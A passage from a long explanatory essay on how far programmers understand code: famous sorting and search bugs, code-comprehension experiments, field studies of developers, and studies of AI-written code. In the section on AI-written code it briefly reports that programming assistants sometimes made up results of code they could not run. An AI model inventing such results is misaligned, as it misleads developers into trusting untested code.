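120, 80, 45, 30

Now 80 is greater than 45 + 30, and 45 is greater than 30, so TimSort stops merging. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the merge has broken the invariant one place further back than TimSort checks.

This mattered because the Java programmers, to save memory, had reserved a limited number of places for the record and had used the invariant to work out how many it needed. Every run except possibly the last has at least 16 items. If the invariant held, the shortest possible run lengths, counted from the end of a record without a short last run, would be 16, 17, 34, 52, 87 and so on. These lengths grow so quickly that 40 places would be enough for the longest list Java allows. De Gouw and colleagues wrote a program that constructs the worst lists and compared the number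 of places these lists need with the number available.

| Items in the list | Places needed | Places reserved in Java |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 5 | 10 |
| 65,536 | 21 | 19, later 24 |
| 131,072 | 23 | 40 |
| 67,108,864 | 41 | 40 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 49 | 40 |

Java stops with an error when the record needs a 41st place. The second row shows an earlier repair. After a bug report, Java's maintainers raised the limit from 19 to 24 places, which fixed the problem for lists of that size but did not change the reasoning behind the limit.

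Researchers found the error while trying to prove that TimSort was free of such errors. They had already verified two simpler sorting methods with KeY, a program for constructing proofs about Java code, and in 2013 they moved on to TimSort as a harder exercise. According to de Gouw and de Boer, they couldn't complete the proof and, on looking closer, found that the reason was a bug in TimSort. They reported it in February 2015, about thirteen years after Peters wrote the algorithm. Their repair checks the last four lengths instead of three. They proved that the repaired version always finishes without an error of this kind, in a proof of more than two million inference steps, but they did not prove that its output is sorted.

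The maintainers of Python, Android, the search library Lucene and a Haskell version changed the merging so that it restores the invariant. Java's maintainers only reserved more places. De Gouw and colleagues objected that this means using an algorithm nobody fully understands, and admitted that they couldn't state a correct invariant for it either. In *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) later reported another bug in the Java version that could make a sort fail partway through.

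### Ordinary and rare behaviour

In most of these cases, the experts reasoned well about something slightly different from the real system. Bentley's proof is right for a machine with unlimited integers, and a middle pivot is a good choice for random and sorted lists. TimSort is a partial exception, because the claim about its invariant was false on any machine. Even so, the false claim caused crashes only because TimSort's record had a fixed size and could run out of room.

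These experts also predicted ordinary behaviour extremely well. Anyone who said that Java's binary search would find an item in a sorted list of fewer than a billion was always right. TimSort runs on billions of devices, and de Gouw and colleagues needed a specially constructed list of 67 million items to crash the repaired Java version. If understanding means predicting what usually happens, these programmers understood their programs about as well as anyone could want. They did badly at what Reid and Vempala call exemplification, which here means finding an input that causes an overflow, a crash or a very slow run.

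Years of successful use did little to correct these errors, because nearly all of it involved ordinary inputs. Small tests can reveal some of them. On an organ-pipe list of 1,000 numbers, a middle-pivot quicksort makes 250,000 comparisons instead of about 11,000, so anyone who counts them will notice. Bentley and McIlroy's test lists had at most 1,025 items. Tests of that size can't reveal the midpoint overflow, because the faulty line and the repaired one produce exactly the same numbers on a list of 1,000 items, or even 100 million.

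A program can also work correctly when the explanation of it is wrong. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Schmitt and Ulbrich (2017) proved that the other main sorting routine in Java's library, a quicksort with two pivots, works. They also found that one of the loop invariants written in its source code, which describe how the program works, was false.

### Why famous failures give no rate

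These stories are a biased sample, so they don't show that experts usually get simple algorithms wrong. People retell them because the programs were famous and the errors surprising. People rarely publish posts about library routines that someone checked and found correct, or at least those posts are shared less widely. The KeY proofs include two simple sorting methods and the two-pivot quicksort, all correct, as well as TimSort, which wasn't. That one failure in four can't be used to estimate how often experts make errors either, since the researchers chose TimSort partly because it was complicated.

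Pattis's survey is different because it gives an error rate. However, that rate is for textbooks, not the code that people run. Bentley and McIlroy's dozen libraries all failed, but they all descended from either McMahon's routine or the Berkeley one, so the failures are closer to two mistakes copied many times than to twelve independent ones.

Undiscovered errors bias the count the other way, making it too low. Wilks and Becker noticed the error they reported because a job that should have taken minutes took hours. Someone with a list of a few thousand items would have waited a little longer and not suspected an error. Even with a complete list of errors, the rate would depend on whether we divide by the number of programs or the number of times they were run. Java's binary search counts as one faulty program out of one, but the share of searches that went wrong in the nine years the error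 was there must have been minute. Measuring how often people mispredict what code will do requires choosing the people and the programs before knowing who will be wrong.

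## Experiments in which people read code and predict what it does

Some experimenters have asked people to repair faulty versions of quicksort and binary search. Others have used code short enough to see at a glance, and many people still mispredicted what it would do.

### Repairing quicksort and binary search with ordinary tools

In *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025), Neumüller, Raschke and Tichy gave 56 people four exercises on a Java program that manages a supermarket chain's sales, orders and deliveries. The participants were 25 students, 16 academics (mostly PhD students) and 15 professional developers with a median of six years' work experience. They could run the code, use a normal programming environment and search the web.

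In two exercises, participants explained what certain variables meant and predicted the output for given inputs. One exercise was about a report on average delivery times, and the other about a product search that uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one word into another.

In the other two exercises, participants had to find, repair and briefly describe an error. One program used quicksort to sort products by profit margin, but it left the pivot out of later stages before the pivot was in its proper place. Some lists were still sorted correctly. The other program used binary search to look up a product in an order, with an off-by-one error that dropped the highest item of each sub-list.

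An error like the second one is easy to make because programmers mark the end of a range in different ways. In the Python binary search shown earlier, `high` is the last position in the range, so discarding the upper half requires `high = middle - 1`. In other versions, `high` is the first position beyond the range, so the correct line is `high = middle`, and `high = middle - 1` discards one item too many. On the list 2, 5, 8, 12, 16, 23, 38, a program with this mistake finds 5, 12, 23 and 38 but fails to find 2, 8 and 16.

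Participants also received a set of tests, some of which failed, so they knew the program was wrong and had an input that showed it. They had to work backwards from a failure to its cause, which is probably the more common situation at work. Bentley's programmers instead had to suspect an error in code they believed was correct.

Half the participants saw a label above each algorithm with its name and a link to its Wikipedia article. The other half saw the same code without labels.

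| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 28 |
| Mean score out of 40.5 | 25.77 | 30.12 |
| Median score | 26.25 | 32.25 |
| Lowest score | 5.5 | 13 |
| Mean time for all four exercises | 76.5 minutes | 77.1 minutes |

The labels improved scores by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.040, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if labels had no effect). But they accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in scores (R²), while programming experience, measured by marks on a short set of programming questions that participants answered beforehand, accounted for 55.8%.

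The evidence that labels help is fairly weak. Neumüller and colleagues emphasise the 23% rise in the median, but the mean rose by 17%. The result also depends on adjusting for experience, since a plain comparison of the two means gives a p-value of about 0.12. When the researchers divided participants into thirds by experience, labels raised the mean by 4.1 points in the lowest third, 8.3 in the middle and 2.3 in the highest. This makes sense if the most experienced participants recognised the algorithms anyway and the least experienced had other difficulties, but each comparison involves only about nine people with labels and nine without.

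Names probably helped because readers could see from them what the code was supposed to do. A reader who knows that a method is a binary search can compare it with a familiar pattern instead of working out its purpose line by line. Several participants said they used the names this way. But eight said recognising the algorithm wasn't their main problem, and some were confused by the different versions they found online, which is understandable because a line that is correct in one version of binary search can be an error in another.

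The study answers the objection that tests on paper and whiteboards forbid everything programmers normally rely on. Its participants could run tests and use tools and the web, but those without labels still lost more than a third of the points on average. This doesn't show how many of them failed to repair quicksort, because Neumüller and colleagues give only combined scores for the four exercises, and partial answers could earn some points.

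Time limits also lowered the scores. In every exercise except the first, many participants worked until the researchers reminded them that time was nearly up. In the two repair exercises, most of the people with labels who finished early got full marks. The others might have done so with more time, so the scores measure what people can work out in roughly 20 minutes per exercise.

The exercises also resembled some real work. Most developers can use a ready-made sorting function, but 15 participants knew of codebases in which someone had written standard algorithms by hand, including bubble sort, quicksort and binary search. They explained that libraries were missing, unsuitable, too slow or expensive to license.

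### People who say they understand

Neumüller and colleagues measured what people could do but didn't ask whether they thought they understood. Reid and Vempala did both when they tried out their five-level scale on 34 students from algorithms courses. They randomly assigned each student Euclid's algorithm or the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm. The students rated their own understanding on a six-point scale, then answered five questions, one for each level.

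About 85% of the students said they understood the algorithm, and most rated their understanding as "fair". Scores fell with each successive question. So the students were right that they understood something, but they mostly understood how to follow the algorithm. Fewer could find an input with a given property or say what a change would do. Of the nine students asked for the Ford-Fulkerson network with six routes, three didn't attempt an answer.

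The decline was measured in only 23 of the 34 students. Reid and Vempala left out anyone who said they didn't understand the algorithm or who completed less than half the questions. They kept all ten doctoral students and excluded 11 of the 24 undergraduates. If the 85% who said they understood the algorithm were 29 students, at least six of the 11 were excluded only because they completed less than half the questions.

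These exclusions probably make the students look better than they were, particularly on the later questions, since people who get stuck tend to stop. But fatigue could have lowered scores on the last questions. A larger study could separate fatigue from difficulty by varying the order of the questions. The GPT-4 models of the time scored close to the doctoral students, but that comparison is now only of historical interest.

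Reid and Vempala used textbook algorithms. Scalabrino and colleagues used 50 methods (named blocks of code), averaging about 38 lines each, from ten open-source Java projects. Their participants were 50 students and 13 professional developers. For each method they read, participants said whether they understood it and answered three questions about what it did. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) reanalysed the resulting 440 judgements in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*.

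In 304 of them, the reader claimed to understand the method. The reader answered all three questions correctly in 77 of those cases (25%), two in 138 (45%), and one or none in 89 (29%). Nobody who had denied understanding a method got more than one answer right, so the claims were somewhat informative. Whether they were exaggerated depends on what counts as understanding. If it means answering at least two questions correctly, 71% of the claims were justified, but only 25% were if it means answering all three. Both figures come from the same readers and the same code, which is another reason not to rely heavily on a single percentage, such as the 5% for quicksort.

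### Tracing, explaining and writing

An interviewer who watches someone trace quicksort on five numbers wants to infer that the person could also explain it, write it or find a list that makes it slow. All of these tasks require knowledge of the same structure, but a person tracing the code only has to follow one input, while a person writing it has to make it work on every input. For example, someone can correctly trace the faulty binary search above for 12, 23 and 38 without reaching the error.

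Reid and Vempala's doctoral students scored higher than the undergraduates on the questions about examples, explanations and changes, but not significantly higher on the first three questions. This suggests that two people can trace and write an algorithm about equally well while one is much better at reasoning about it. But with only 23 students, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference on the first three questions.

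Even if tracing and writing scores rose together in a large sample, that wouldn't show that improving one skill improves the other. Suppose half of a class has programmed for years and scores 80 on both tests, while the other half has just started and scores 40 on both. The scores would correlate perfectly because years of programming improved both skills. But a month of tracing practice might raise the beginners' tracing scores to 60 and leave their writing scores at 40.

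Neumüller and colleagues decided who got labels, so the difference between the two groups is evidence that labels improve scores, although the effect is small. Experience, which they could not assign, is much more strongly related to the scores, but this could be because practice improves people's reasoning about code, because people who reason well about code do more programming, or because the two sets of questions tested similar skills. A teacher therefore can't use the 55.8% figure to estimate how much an extra year of practice would help.

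A researcher could test whether tracing helps with writing code by giving tracing exercises to a random half of a class while the other half spends the same time on something else. Both halves would then write a program for an algorithm that neither had practised. If the tracing group did better, the skill would have transferred. The same design could test whether tracing practice helps people find inputs that make a program slow, which is closer to what the developers who misjudged quicksort needed to do.

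Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to assume that being able to trace code is necessary for predicting its behaviour more broadly, but may not be enough. A person who can't follow the code on one input is unlikely to predict much about its behaviour on others.

### Tiny pieces of C

A reader of quicksort has to keep track of the piles, remember where each call will resume and think about lists other than the one at hand, all at once. *Understanding misunderstandings in source code* (Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues, 2017) removed nearly all of these difficulties by showing 73 people very short C programs and asking what each would output. *Atoms of Confusion* (Gopstein, 2017) uses "confusion" to mean that a programmer believes code will behave differently from how it does, which is a failure of prediction.

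One of the programs contained these lines:

```
#define M1 64 - 1
V1 = M1 * 2;
```

`#define` replaces `M1` with the text `64 - 1` before the program is translated into machine instructions, without calculating its value. The second line therefore becomes `V1 = 64 - 1 * 2;`. Multiplication comes before subtraction, so `V1` is 64 − 2 = 62. It is natural to expect 126 instead, by reading `M1` as the number 63 and doubling it.

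The researchers paired each confusing program with a plainer version that did the same thing. In this case, the plainer version contained `64 - 1 * 2`. People also get tired and make arithmetic slips, but those errors should affect both versions about equally, so any extra errors on the confusing version must come from how it was written.

Gopstein and colleagues tested 19 patterns, taken from winning entries in a contest for the most obscure C program, and used three examples of each. Fifteen patterns, which they called "atoms of confusion", caused significantly more errors than their plainer versions. The table gives some of the effect sizes from their conference talk. An effect size of 0.1 counts as small and anything above 0.5 as large.

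| Code | What the computer does | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| `printf("%d", 013)` | Prints 11, because a leading zero means that the number is in base eight | 0.60 |
| `#define M1 64-1`, then `2*M1` | Calculates 2 × 64 − 1 = 127 | 0.36 |
| `V1 = V2++` | Gives `V1` the old value of `V2`, then adds one to `V2` | 0.34 |
| `(double)(3/2)` | Gives 1.0, because it divides whole numbers first and drops the remainder | 0.29 |
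| `if (V) F(); G();` | Runs `G` whether or not the condition holds | 0.14 |
| `"abcdef"+3` | Refers to the text from the fourth letter onwards, "def" | 0.01 |

For the first pattern, the share of correct answers was 60 percentage points lower than for the plain version, `printf("%d", 11)`. The program with the pattern is only one line long, but predicting its output requires knowing a rule of the language, which someone can't work out by studying the line. Other patterns may mislead even people who know the relevant rule, because they have to remember to apply it. Most C programmers have probably learned that `if` without braces covers only one statement, but the layout can make it look as if it covers more.

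An effect near zero means only that the plainer version was no easier, and people may still have misunderstood both. When the researchers later looked at the remaining errors in longer programs, they found that expressions like `"ab"+1` still confused people.

A correct answer doesn't prove understanding either. If the macro program added 2 instead of multiplying by 2, a reader who wrongly took `M1` to be the number 63 would calculate 63 + 2 = 65, and the computer would also get 65, from 64 − 1 + 2. A single output is a poor test unless the examiner picks an input on which the likely misunderstandings lead to wrong answers.

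In a second experiment, 43 other people predicted the output of four complete programs from the same contest. The researchers tidied the layout and replaced the names, then produced two versions of each program, one with the confusing patterns and one without. Nobody saw both versions of the same program. People who saw the versions without the patterns were five times as likely to get the whole output right and a quarter as likely to give up. So the small patterns also cause errors in complete programs, where readers have more to keep track of.

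The programs came from a contest that rewards obscurity, so error rates on them would greatly overstate how often people misread ordinary code. But Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects*, examined 14 popular C and C++ projects and found that the 15 patterns occur millions of times in programs such as Linux and the GCC compiler. According to *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026), bug fixes are 1.25 times as likely as other changes to remove such patterns. This is consistent with the patterns causing bugs, but programmers may also tidy nearby code when they fix a bug.

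The result has held up only partly in Java. Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, tested 14 patterns on 132 computer science students. Seven of the patterns made mistakes more likely, by factors of 2.7 to 56. The students judged ten of the 14 more confusing or less readable than the plain versions, so their judgments didn't exactly match their errors.

*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites a survey in which most programmers recognised certain patterns as confusing but were often reluctant to rewrite code that already worked. The paper also compared people's brain responses to confusing code with language models' perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a piece of text a lower probability. The two tended to rise at the same places in the code. Because perplexity depends on what was common in a model's training text, this suggests that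 people find such code confusing partly because it is unusual.

It is much harder to predict from the code alone how well people will understand it. De Silva and colleagues trained ten kinds of machine-learning model to do this, using Scalabrino's data and a larger set of readability ratings. The models often did no better than simple guessing rules. They did much better when they only had to predict which of two pieces of code was easier, beating those rules in 96.8% of the set-ups where they predicted people's combined judgements. This is another reason to compare two versions of the same program, as Gopstein and colleagues did, instead of trying to measure how difficult one program is on its own.

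### Arithmetic that looks familiar

The C patterns are at least partly a matter of style, and a programmer can avoid most of them. Floating-point arithmetic, the standard way computers handle numbers with a fractional part, is harder to avoid. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of binary digits, so they have to round most results. With the usual 64-bit numbers, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6.

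In *Do Developers Understand IEEE Floating Point?*, Dinda and Hetland (2018) tested 199 people on floating-point arithmetic. About a third were PhD students, a quarter were academic staff, and most of the rest were software engineers or researchers. Nearly all had written programs that used floating-point numbers. They read 15 statements, most with a short piece of code, and marked each one true, false or "don't know".

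On average, participants got 8.5 questions right and 4.0 wrong, chose "don't know" for 2.3 and left 0.2 blank. Dinda and Hetland describe this as only slightly better than chance, because someone who guessed every answer would get 7.5 right. That comparison slightly understates how well participants did, because those who chose "don't know" gave up the half mark that a guess would have earned on average. If they had guessed on those questions and the blanks too, they would have scored about 9.75. They got 68% of the questions they answered right.

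Some of the wrong answers came from false beliefs rather than guesses. On two of the questions, more than three-quarters of participants were wrong, whereas guessing would have made only about half of them wrong. The score alone doesn't show this, because participants who knew 4.5 answers and guessed the other eight, half of them correctly, would also get 8.5 right and 4.0 wrong.

One of the two questions asked whether `a == a`, which tests whether a number equals itself, is always true. It isn't, because dividing 0.0 by 0.0 produces a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which the standard defines as not equal to anything, including itself. Only 16.6% of participants answered correctly. The other question was about `1.0/0.0`, which gives infinity. Only 11.6% knew this, and most thought it would produce NaN.

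The second mistake can have worse consequences than the first. NaN usually spreads through later calculations and appears in the final result, where someone will probably notice it. Infinity can disappear if a later step divides 1 by it, because the result is 0, which looks like an ordinary answer. About 30% of participants also did not reject the false claim that the computer would by default alert the program when such values arise.

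Participants did much better on some other questions. About 80% knew that `((a + b) - a) == b` can be false. For example, if `a` is 10,000,000,000,000,000 and `b` is 1, rounding removes the 1 in the first step, so the left side is 0. But only 55% correctly said that `(a + 1.0) == a` can be true, which the same value of `a` shows. One plausible explanation is that some participants remembered a warning about the order of operations without connecting it to rounding. The two questions also differ in other ways that might explain the gap.

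Training made little difference. Participants who had taken formal courses on floating-point arithmetic scored at most about one point above the average. The best predictor of a participant's score was the size of the largest program they had written, but people who had written more than a million lines still got about four answers out of 15 wrong. Physical scientists, and engineers from fields other than computing and electrical engineering, scored at chance level, even though they may use this arithmetic most. Dinda and Hetland recruited participants by asking contacts to forward an email, so the exact figures may not hold for developers in general. However, they looked for people whose work depends on floating-point numbers and expected them to know more than most programmers.

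The errors resemble Bentley's mistake about the midpoint of a binary search. In both cases the code looks like school arithmetic, and nothing in the notation shows that the computer follows different rules.

Participants were much more cautious about unfamiliar topics. Dinda and Hetland also asked three true-or-false questions about hardware features and compiler settings that make programs faster but can change their results. On average, participants answered "don't know" to 2.2 of the three and got only 0.2 wrong. Dinda and Hetland suggest that participants' training may never have covered these details. People have little reason to think they understand a setting they have never studied, such as `--ffast-math`, whereas arithmetic has been familiar to them since childhood.

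## How much engineers understand of the systems they work on

Unlike most participants in these experiments, developers at work can spend weeks on one program, run it as often as they like and ask questions of the person who wrote it. But their programs are far larger. One project in a field study of developers in China had 11 million lines of code. Someone reading 1,000 lines an hour would need about five and a half working years to read it all once. Nobody on such a project can know all the code as thoroughly as a person can know quicksort, so developers have to choose which parts to understand.

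### How developers spend their time

In *Measuring program comprehension* (2018), Xia, Bao and colleagues recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 78 professional developers for two weeks, a total of 3,148 working hours. The developers worked on seven projects at two outsourcing companies. On average, they spent 57.6% of their time on comprehension, 24.0% on navigation (such as searching and moving between files), 5.0% on editing and 13.4% on other things.

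That is more than eleven hours of comprehension for every hour of editing, but the ratio depends heavily on how the recording software classified activity. It counted every pause of between one second and five minutes as comprehension, even if the developer was planning the next line or looking out of the window. To check the software, two developers each reviewed four hours of video, and their percentages were within a quarter of a percentage point of the software's. The check could not measure whether the recorded developers understood the code any better afterwards.

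Difficulty probably explains much of the time developers spend on comprehension, though thoroughness may also contribute, because senior developers spent a smaller share of their time this way than junior ones. Xia and colleagues also examined 200 sessions in which someone had spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension, and found missing or inadequate comments in 92 of them and meaningless names in 75. One method used five file readers called `br1` to `br5`, and developers kept going back to see which was which.

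### Doing the job without understanding everything

For *How Do Professional Developers Comprehend Software?* (2012), Roehm, Tiarks and colleagues watched 28 developers at seven companies in Germany and Spain. Each developer worked for 45 minutes on a task of their own choosing while thinking aloud, then answered questions for another 45 minutes.

The paper's abstract states that developers "try to avoid program comprehension". The main evidence is that 14 of them copied existing code or documentation and adapted the copy. One did this because he didn't know where else the program used the original and couldn't test every use. Another had to recreate a feature from a different customer's version of the program. He copied large blocks of code, switched all of it off, and then switched methods back on as the compiler (which translates code for the computer) reported them missing. When the warnings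 stopped, he had the methods he needed but hadn't tried to find out how each one worked.

Most of these people said they copied code to save effort, and only a few said they wanted to avoid having to understand it, so "avoid" seems too strong for most of them. Sixteen of the 28 also used a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program while it runs. They seem to have wanted only as much understanding as the task required. Roehm and colleagues warn against treating their counts as rates for the profession, since the sample was small. Having an observer in the room may also have made people more thorough than usual.

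### False beliefs about what code can lead to

Reading only the code a task seems to require is risky because the code that matters may be somewhere else. LaToza and Myers (2010) studied this problem in *Developers Ask Reachability Questions*. A reachability question is a search for code that meets some condition, across all the paths a program can actually take. One example is finding everything that can make a certain part of the screen update. The number of calls to follow grows quickly with depth. If every method calls three others, there are 3⁵ = 243 calls at the fifth level, and some of those paths may never occur when the program runs.

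In a laboratory study, 13 developers each had two 90-minute sessions to make changes to jEdit, a text editor with 54,720 lines of Java that they didn't know. They spent 68% of their time investigating the code, but half of their changes contained a bug. LaToza and Myers linked eight of the faulty changes, about half, to reachability questions. In six of the eight, the developer had made a false assumption. In one, the developer assumed a method was fast enough to call more often, but it triggered a hidden call to an extremely slow library function. In another, the developer removed a call that seemed to have no further effects, but the call had been clearing a flag, and a feature elsewhere stopped working without it.

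Mayer expected that someone who understands a component can probably work out how it behaves inside a bigger module. These developers could read each method well enough, but they made mistakes about how distant methods affected each other, which they had no particular reason to check.

The researchers deliberately chose hard tasks, taken from places where jEdit's programmers had left the comment "HACK", and one participant called them typical of a "bad day". The share of ordinary changes that contain bugs is therefore lower than half. To find out how common the problem is in normal work, LaToza and Myers surveyed 460 developers at Microsoft and then watched 17 of them.

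The survey listed 12 questions that can lead to this kind of search, and developers reported asking more than nine a day. The most frequent was "What are the implications of this change?", which 63% found at least somewhat hard to answer. Developers with more experience, or more time on their codebase, asked such questions about as often as others and found them no easier. They may be given harder changes to make, but the survey didn't measure this.

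The observations support what people reported. LaToza and Myers examined the five longest bouts of debugging and the five longest investigations of a planned change, and nine of the ten centred on a reachability question. One developer took 66 minutes to find the code behind an error message, partly because a wrong setting in his project made his searches unreliable.

### Why partial understanding is often enough

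Most software works well enough to use even though nobody understands all of it. One reason is that programmers divide it into components with interfaces, which specify what each component does and how to call it, but not how it works inside. A developer who calls a library's sorting routine relies on getting the list back in order, and the library's maintainers can replace quicksort with heapsort without telling the developers who use it. So each developer needs to know one component well, plus the interfaces of the components it uses.

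Tests check that a component does what its interface specifies on chosen inputs. Monitoring, which means recording errors and running times while people use the program, can catch some of what the tests missed. Wilks and Becker hadn't predicted that their sorting job would be slow, but they noticed it and could stop the job. Monitoring is a good substitute for prediction only when a failure is easy to see and to undo.

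Colleagues hold much of the remaining knowledge. Seventeen of the developers in the study by Roehm et al. considered talking to colleagues a more important source of information than documentation, and one said that most knowledge was "in comments or experts' heads".

There is a good case that learning more than a routine's interface is often a waste of time. A developer who used 200 library routines and spent Mayer's hour on each would need five working weeks, and would probably still miss the serious errors, since experts who spent far longer on binary search and TimSort missed the errors in them. Years of use by thousands of people are better evidence of how a routine usually behaves than one person's hour studying its code.

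The argument is weaker for behaviour that the interface doesn't mention. A sorting routine's interface often specifies the order of the output but not the speed, and the slow library call in jEdit was four calls away from the method the developer was looking at. Dividing up the knowledge can also leave gaps, because two people may each know their own component thoroughly without either knowing that one component calls the other ten thousand times a second. The division also requires parts with clear boundaries. Programmers design these into software, but training may not produce them in a neural network.

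### Naur's two teams

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that the most important knowledge about a program can't be written down. In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, he called this knowledge the program's theory. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, why each part of the program is the way it is, and how best to fit in a new requirement.

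Naur's main example is a compiler. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the code, full documentation and the first group's advice. Even so, several of its proposals made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length. They were patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later developed the compiler for years without the first group's help. Naur reports that the original structure was still visible by then, but the additions had made it useless. He concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, and that nobody can rebuild the theory from documentation alone.

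The field studies support part of Naur's argument. Ten of Roehm's participants said that working out the reasons behind code was exhausting, yet the researchers didn't see anyone write down the reasons for their own. But Naur's conclusion goes further than his evidence. The second group may have been less skilled or had less time, and one compiler isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. Programmers also regularly take over old systems, though they do it slowly. The people who built a program can lose its theory without leaving. One developer told Roehm and colleagues that he would quickly forget the reasons for his own code if he didn't document them.

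Naur's view conflicts less with the case for tested components than it seems to. Someone can use a compiler knowing only its interface, but to change it they also need to know why it works the way it does. Most developers do both kinds of work.

### Code that AI wrote

AI models now write much of the code at some companies, so a team can own a program that none of its members wrote. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase in May 2026. In July, Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, described an AI-assisted port of 535,496 lines of Bun that took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is about 100 lines a minute over eight-hour days, too fast for one person to read closely.

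Neither figure measures understanding. Anthropic's engineers may have studied every line before accepting it. A port is meant to preserve what a program does, so people who knew the old Bun may still know a lot about the new one. A company whose staff write all their code by hand can also own plenty of code that nobody remembers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly notes that records of AI use show people using skills they already have far more readily than they show whether people are gaining new ones.

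The case for relying on tested components applies only partly to AI-generated code. A library routine may have been in use for years, but newly generated code hasn't been used at all, so the developers who accept it have to test it themselves. They also have to know what the AI model has and hasn't done. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched 11,429 conversations about Python from 2023 and 2024. In 450 of them, the user seemed to expect something the assistant couldn't do, such as run code or open a web page. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these cases, and sometimes it made up a result. Many assistants can now run code, so that mistake may be less common, but a developer who wrongly believes that code has passed its tests has little reason to check it.

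### What people learn when AI writes the code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether developers learn less about a library when AI helps them use it. They gave 52 developers two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program works on other jobs while one is waiting. One task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half of the developers, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. All the developers had up to 35 minutes and were told to finish as fast as they could. They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

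According to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the hand-coders 67%. This gap of 17 percentage points, which the paper gives as 17%, is a quarter of the hand-coders' score and is statistically significant (p = 0.01). The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions, and debugging is the skill that people who supervise AI-written code most need.

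Before the tasks, six hand-coders but only three people in the AI group got full marks on a quiz about asynchronous programming, which might explain a little of the difference between the groups. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using it from screen recordings, and participants who asked for explanations or asked only about concepts did better on the quiz after the tasks. But they chose these approaches themselves, so they may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

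In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked people about their own programs rather than about a library. First, 54 computer science students built a web version of tic-tac-toe on a 5 × 5 board. The researchers randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that supplied only general snippets of up to five lines. Afterwards, the students answered up to 12 questions about their code while seeing only short extracts from it.

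Students with the agent built more accurate games in less time, but they scored much lower on the questions (a large effect size, above 0.8). Among these students, scores on a background quiz on web programming predicted how well they understood their code but not how good their games were. A working program was therefore weak evidence that the student understood it, and counting merged lines has the same problem.

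Students with the agent were worse at three of the four kinds of question: recognising which elements their code contained, telling their own code from an equivalent version, and saying what an extract was for. They showed no clear deficit on the fourth kind, saying how the website would change if someone altered an extract, which is the closest of the four to predicting behaviour. Each student answered at most three questions of this fourth kind, so the study could have missed a real difference.

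All the students then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent. Those who had used the agent earlier did slightly better, but they had started with more complete games. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this, those students did worse. This result is less certain than the others, because a student who completed the game with only the chatbot was probably stronger than one who completed it with the agent, and a 12-question background quiz may not fully correct for that.

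Memory for code also suffers when students work with AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of the 26 students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of code right after the session, compared with 48% of the 29 who had its help. Recall is a crude measure of understanding, though, because someone can understand quicksort without remembering its variable names.

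AI may do less harm when people use it to read existing code. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help did not significantly affect people's answers to questions about such code, although their reaction times, a measure of mental workload, were 11.2% longer with it. The harm in the other experiments may therefore come from having AI write the code rather than from using AI in general.

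Programmers' reports of their own understanding mostly agree with the tests. About 64% of the students in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) thought they understood their own code better than AI-generated code, and fewer than 6% disagreed. In the survey in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), respondents said that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do and less often stepped through it with a debugger. They said they found and fixed bugs about as often as before.

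The experiments by Shen and Tamkin and by Balepur and colleagues used models that are now old, and each lasted a few hours at most. Newer models make fewer mistakes but can also do more of the work, so engineers who use them could understand their systems better or worse than those who used the older models. Neither experiment followed engineers through months of maintaining a system written largely by AI, as engineers do at Anthropic and perhaps at Bun.

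Over months, AI may also change what developers learn from one another. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study about junior developers, found that most participants thought learning through AI tended to be shallower. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, because they had already got the answer from AI. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and architecture, which are much closer to what Naur meant by a program's theory.

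## When knowing how a system is built does and does not yield predictions

A team that has lost what Naur called a program's theory usually still has the code, and with it the program's whole structure. But mathematicians have proved that no tool can predict the behaviour of every program from its code. Their results still allow many predictions about particular programs, and experiments on people give some idea of what those predictions depend on.

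### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem asks for a method that can determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. The British mathematician Alan Turing published the essential argument against such a method in 1936. Suppose someone has written a function `halts(program, data)` that always gives the right answer. Another programmer could then write this:

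```
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
    return "stopped"
```

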